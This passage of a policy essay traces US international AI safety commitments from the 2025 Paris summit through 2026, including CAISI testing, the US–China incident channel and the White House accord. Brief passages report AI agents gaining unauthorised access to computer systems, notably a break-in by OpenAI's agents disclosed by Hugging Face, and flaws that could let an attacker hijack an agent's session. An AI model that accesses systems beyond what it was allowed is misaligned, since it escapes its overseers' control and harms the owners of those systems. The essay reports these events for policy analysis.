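France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It followed the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for it. Vice President JD Vance, who had taken office three weeks earlier, told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", according to the law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). His four priorities, none of which concerned catastrophic risk, were to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make it good for workers.

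Vance objected mainly to caution as the organising idea of the summits, and he did not dismiss safety altogether. In an edited transcript, lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), he promises to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that threaten Americans and asks for international rules that help AI develop instead of strangling it. He accepts that some safety concerns remain but argues that leaders should concentrate on the opportunity.

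The United States then refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025). About 60 governments and organisations, including China, signed it. The statement dealt mostly with access to AI, competition between companies, jobs and energy use. It praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, but it did not mention weapons or loss of control and set no thresholds. The United States therefore withheld its support from a general text on inclusive AI, but did not reject any specific measure on catastrophic risk.

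Britain did not sign either. Its government complained that the statement did too little on the harder questions of national security, which is close to the opposite of Vance's complaint. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought Britain's decision reflected American priorities, according to Context. Both explanations could be true. The British case at least shows that refusing to sign in Paris did not in itself mean opposing work on catastrophic risk, though Vance's speech made the American refusal look like opposition.

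### The renamed institute and the Action Plan

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left on 5 February 2025, and Context reported later that month that the new government had sidelined the institute. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

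Lutnick nevertheless told CAISI to do much of what the institute had done before. It was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main examples. These overlap with the severe risks ministers had described at Seoul, but the list did not include loss of control. CAISI was also to look for hidden flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems.

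The larger change was in the institute's foreign role. Under Biden, it chaired a network meant to develop common approaches to testing. Lutnick wanted CAISI to represent American interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, it contained 90 recommendations, backed by three executive orders. Most of the recommendations were about building data centres, removing regulations and exporting American technology. But one passage warned that the most powerful models might soon create new national security risks through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommended that CAISI work with developers and other agencies to test for those risks. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems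 and understanding how they reach their outputs, which is relevant to loss of control.

The Action Plan does better than the UN resolution led by Biden's diplomats on the first of the five questions, whether a text names a catastrophic risk. It also names an actor, CAISI. But its recommendations were addressed to American agencies and set no dates, and no other government could treat them as a promise.

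The White House's AI Action Plan accused forums including the UN, the OECD and the G7 of promoting burdensome regulation and "vague" codes of conduct, and of giving way to Chinese influence. The criticism of vagueness was partly fair, since the G7 code left each company to decide what counted as a substantial risk. The plan proposed resisting such efforts rather than writing a more precise code.

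CAISI soon acted on the instruction to test. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described ongoing tests of their systems by CAISI and the British institute. OpenAI said CAISI had found flaws in one of the company's agents that could have let an attacker take control of the computer session the agent was using.

### The UN, the Network and the scientific report

Trump and one of his advisers gave very different impressions of American policy at the UN in September 2025. On 23 September Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to verify compliance. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

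Trump's proposal was more specific about biological weapons than anything the Biden administration had put through the General Assembly, since it named a danger, an actor and a product. But it gave no date, and it treated AI as a tool for detecting weapons programmes, so it would not have restricted a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Kratsios's statement had clearer consequences. In February 2026 the United States voted against the appointment of members to the UN's new scientific panel on AI, although it had supported the 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which UN members committed to creating such a panel.

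The United States stayed in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes but stopped leading it. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name describes the Network's work fairly well, because its first joint test measured school mathematics and reading comprehension. In mid-2025 the members also ran a joint exercise on AI agents that covered cybersecurity, so the Network had moved closer to catastrophic risk before Britain became coordinator.

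The clearest withdrawal of support concerned the scientific report on frontier AI that governments had promised at Bletchley. The United States declined to endorse the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published in February 2026, though American officials had commented on drafts. Endorsing it would have had little downside for the administration, because the report contains findings and no policy demands. The refusal is therefore good evidence of a change in attitude, but it does little to show that the United States broke a promise, since it had agreed at Bletchley only to nominate experts.

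Two weeks later the United States did endorse a summit declaration, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In all, 88 countries and international organisations supported it, including China and Britain. The declaration was voluntary and dealt mainly with access, growth, skills and trustworthy AI. Kratsios repeated at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Paris and New Delhi suggest that the Trump administration would accept a general and voluntary text if it liked the theme. Biden's negotiators had signed texts that were just as loose, but they had wanted some of them to name catastrophic risks.

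### Testing after Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) describes how concern about the model pushed the administration towards oversight. CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

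Biden's institute had announced such agreements only with Anthropic and OpenAI, and had published two pre-release tests. CAISI's total may include much smaller exercises, so it is not directly comparable with that count. But by May 2026 the Trump administration had agreements with more of the leading American developers than Biden's had announced.

For a few weeks the administration also seemed as if it might go further than Biden. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which developers would release models only "after they've been proven safe", as the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs. That would have been a licensing system for releasing models, which no Biden measure had created. The order Trump signed in June instead kept early access voluntary and ruled out licences.

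The White House completed its framework for the voluntary tests on 3 August 2026. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the framework covers models' hacking abilities. But the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished in September.

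CAISI's own work had become less visible too. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed accounts that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a system could help an attacker. For that reason, the joint reports of 2024 had included scores and methods but no instructions for misuse, and the UK institute had withheld its findings on biology. A complete halt goes much further, because it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether CAISI tests thoroughly or whether companies respond to what it finds.

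By November the body had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not just for systems that surpass humans. CAISSI had no permanent director, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Officials had fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor had resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared political interference, while others thought closer contact with the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

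Funding barely changed. The centre receives $10 million a year, which was also the ceiling Congress set for its first year under Biden. That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Even the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered the centre underfunded, according to Goldman.

### The agreements with China

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the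 channel, but said of the name only that it respected the American choice of words (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

The channel meets the test for a commitment better than most of Biden's summit texts. It has two named actors, an agreement to establish something, and a result that an outsider could confirm. But its purpose is much less clear. The White House gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would count or what each side would disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. So a government that stayed silent after a serious accident could say the agreement didn't cover it.

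In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. He thinks that before the channel could work, each government would need a domestic system for large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other and appoint technical staff to handle the messages. The United States has no general federal rule requiring such reports, although California and New York have passed their own reporting laws. Without a federal rule, Washington could pass on only what companies chose to tell it or what it discovered itself.

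Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, connected the dialogue with catastrophic risk more directly than the written agreement did. He said the dialogue could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). These risks resemble the examples in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which China had not signed. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent added that the two countries expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from the Russian state agency Sputnik). This was a weak commitment, comparable to the plans made at Bletchley, but it was new because China had stayed out of the Bletchley statement on testing.

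Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would be wider than the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's two descriptions may differ in scope, because "any military decisions" would include choosing a target for a single drone and "major military actions" might not.

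No written statement from the meeting contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. By contrast, both governments published the Lima sentence in 2024 in nearly identical words. The newer agreement is known mainly from one minister's television interview, so it is weaker evidence of what China accepted, even if its scope is greater.

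It is also unclear whether the dialogue met separately in November as planned. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but added that "we have to watch it", VOA reports. His administration was willing to make arrangements with one rival government but rejected rules made by international bodies.

### The White House accord

Four days after the September summit, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent models from getting into computer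 systems without permission. The other layers are an internal team that must make sure those controls work, an independent external auditor, and board oversight.

Two months earlier, Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which helps to explain the clause on unauthorised access. The companies agreed that their tools should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The clause deals with a form of loss of control that the Seoul ministers had written about as a possibility and that had since happened.

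The accord has stronger checks than the promises companies made at Seoul, because it provides for an outside auditor. It is weaker on thresholds, since accounts of the text describe controls, audits and reviews, but no level of risk at which a company must stop. The US government had only "noted" the Seoul promises, whereas Trump signed the accord, though this did not commit the government to do anything if a company failed an audit. Trump presented the accord as the industry regulating itself, and it appears to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

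On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal policy and, according to Crowell & Moring, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027. Nothing the White House has published gives it a role in enforcing the accord. According to El Cronista, Trump ruled out federal regulation, although some of the companies had asked for it.

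The table applies the five questions to the measures of 2026.

| Measure | Names a catastrophic risk? | Who must act? | Strength of wording | Result or date? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | Yes, through its remit: cyber, biological and chemical | CAISI and the companies | Voluntary agreement | Tests before release, with no set number | No outsider, because CAISI stopped publishing |
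| Framework for voluntary tests | In part: hacking | Government testers and willing companies | Voluntary | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| US–China incident channel | Not in the agreement itself | Both governments | "Agreed" to establish | A channel, with no starting date | Each government |
| US–China dialogue | Only in Bessent's account of its topics | Both governments | "Agreed" to hold | A meeting by November 2026 | Each government |
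| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | In part: autonomous military action | Both leaders | "Should", as Bessent reported it | None | No one |
| White House accord | Yes: cyber, biological and chemical | Six companies | Voluntary promise | Controls and audits | An external auditor |

The Trump administration's measures have the same main weaknesses as Biden's texts. Companies carry most of the duties, the wording is voluntary, and it is rarely possible to show that the government has failed. Trump's measures more often describe things that officials or companies will set up, and less often state principles. They also involve far fewer governments. Australia, Japan and Kenya took part in the Seoul process and the Network, but they have no part in a channel between Washington and Beijing.

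### What happened to each earlier undertaking

Whether there was a reversal depends on what happened to each of Biden's undertakings. In the next table, "withdrawn" means that the Trump administration openly ended or opposed something, and "lapsed" means that it let the matter drop. The last row is a domestic measure that Biden had not promised to other governments, but people often cite it in arguments about the change.

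| Undertaking under Biden | What happened after January 2025 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership between the US and UK institutes | Both went on testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Continued |
| A role in seeing that outside evaluations take place | CAISI reached agreements with three more developers | Continued |
| A plan to invest in public testing | Congress kept funding at about $10 million a year | Continued |
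| A plan to share test results | CAISI reportedly had to stop publishing in 2026; private exchanges are unknown | Lapsed, at least in public |
| Support for the international scientific report | The United States declined to endorse the 2026 edition | Withdrawn |
| The network of institutes | The United States stayed a member but gave up the lead | Continued, in weaker form |
| Threshold proposals before the Paris summit | The deadline passed three weeks into Trump's term | Lapsed |
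| Monitoring of the G7 code | The OECD went on publishing companies' reports | Continued, by the OECD |
| Principles in the UN resolution of March 2024 | The United States stopped promoting UN work on AI | Lapsed |
| The UN scientific panel promised in the Global Digital Compact | The United States voted against appointing its members | Withdrawn |
| Council of Europe treaty | No president has sought ratification | Lapsed |
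| Human control of nuclear decisions | The administration repeated the principle in 2025 and 2026 | Continued |
| Talks with China on AI risk | The governments agreed on a new dialogue in September 2026 | Later revived |
| Political Declaration on military AI | No announced withdrawal | Unclear |
| Domestic rules on safety reports and model weights | Trump revoked the first; the Commerce Department dropped the second | Withdrawn |

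Of the 14 international undertakings, six continued in some form and the Trump administration openly withdrew from two, so no single word, such as "reversal", describes what happened. The two it left were bodies for studying AI, and neither dealt directly with preventing a catastrophe. The count is only a rough guide because it gives a nuclear principle the same weight as a plan to share data.

### Three readings of the change

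The most common reading is that policy reversed sharply. Elly Rostoum, in an opinion article for CEPA, called the Action Plan "a sharp reversal" in governance, industrial policy and national security. Her best evidence is domestic. Trump dismantled Biden's requirements that developers disclose safety data and that federal agencies check their systems for bias, along with his restrictions on chip exports.

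Supporters and critics described the change in similar terms, so policy probably did change direction. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised Vance for rejecting the precautionary approach to regulation. CyberScoop (2025) also reported from Paris that innovation and competition with China had become bigger priorities.

The table supports this reading for the domestic rules and for American attitudes to the UN, but not for testing. Rostoum herself notes that the Action Plan addressed the security of AI systems, with the Defense Department and NIST among the agencies responsible. Much of what she lists as abandoned, such as civil rights audits, belongs to the wider agenda of trustworthy AI and had little bearing on catastrophic risk, so the reversal looks larger on bias than on biological weapons.

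A second group sees continuity despite the rhetoric. In spring 2025, the law firm WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration's AI Regulatory Approach* suggested that there "may be more continuity than some expect". It noted that Trump had left Biden's national security memorandum in force, along with a later order on data centres. Several AI companies had also asked the administration to keep the safety institute. However, WilmerHale saw no sign that the Commerce Department would complete the rule on safety reports.

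WilmerHale's forecast did quite well. The institute survived under another name, and the memorandum lasted until June 2026. A year after the forecast, Goldman found the administration close to adopting many of the policies it had opposed. But her article also quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who called the turn towards oversight "a 180 for the Trump administration". That suggests the administration had earlier been moving in a different direction, which is evidence against simple continuity. Continuity was strongest in what technical staff did and much weaker in what political leaders were prepared to support in public. By late 2026 it had weakened in testing too, because CAISI had stopped publishing.

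The third reading is that Trump reversed the American stance and its diplomacy, but had few binding commitments to revoke. It fits the international rows of the table best. The United States gave up the chair of the Network, refused to endorse the scientific report and told the UN that it rejected global governance of AI. These were real changes, and other governments noticed them, but none required Trump to withdraw from a treaty in force or break a promise to test or restrict a dangerous model, because Biden had made no such promise to anyone.

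The claim that little was binding holds for the international texts but not for American law, where the reporting rule had imposed real duties on companies. It can also make the diplomatic change sound less serious than it was, because a country can do considerable damage to a common project without breaching any of its terms.

### Whether the direction mattered more than the promises

A critic of Trump's policy could therefore accept every mark in the table and still object that it measures the wrong thing. Weak promises can lead to strong ones, as the ozone convention led to the Montreal Protocol. On this view, the change in policy in 2025 prevented the next agreement, which might have set common thresholds or made testing before release a normal requirement. This mattered more because most frontier developers are in the United States, and other governments had little reason to negotiate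 limits on models that Washington had told them it would not restrict.

In February 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a related worry, telling Context that the administration's campaign against regulation might encourage American companies to stop developing their safety frameworks. Several companies weakened their pledges to pause in 2026, so he was at least partly right about the outcome. Competition between them is enough to explain the change, so it is hard to say how much the government's attitude contributed.

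The objection depends on what the United States would have done otherwise, and there is little evidence about that. Biden's executive order asked diplomats to seek voluntary commitments, not a binding agreement, and his administration's last eight months, after Seoul, produced no known common threshold. The ozone negotiators moved from a framework to firm limits because governments wanted those limits, and in January 2025 there was no visible sign that governments wanted them for frontier AI.

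Events in 2026 weaken the objection further but do not remove it. After Mythos and the summer's hacking incidents, the administration returned to testing and to talks with China, though no international promise obliged it to. The danger motivated it more than the Bletchley and Seoul texts did. But officials could respond quickly partly because Biden had left them an institute with staff, methods and working relationships with two developers. Their response would have been easier still if governments had already agreed how capable of hacking a model must be before it needs special safeguards. Instead, the White House wrote its own test for hacking in the summer of 2026, four months after Mythos appeared, and kept the result secret.
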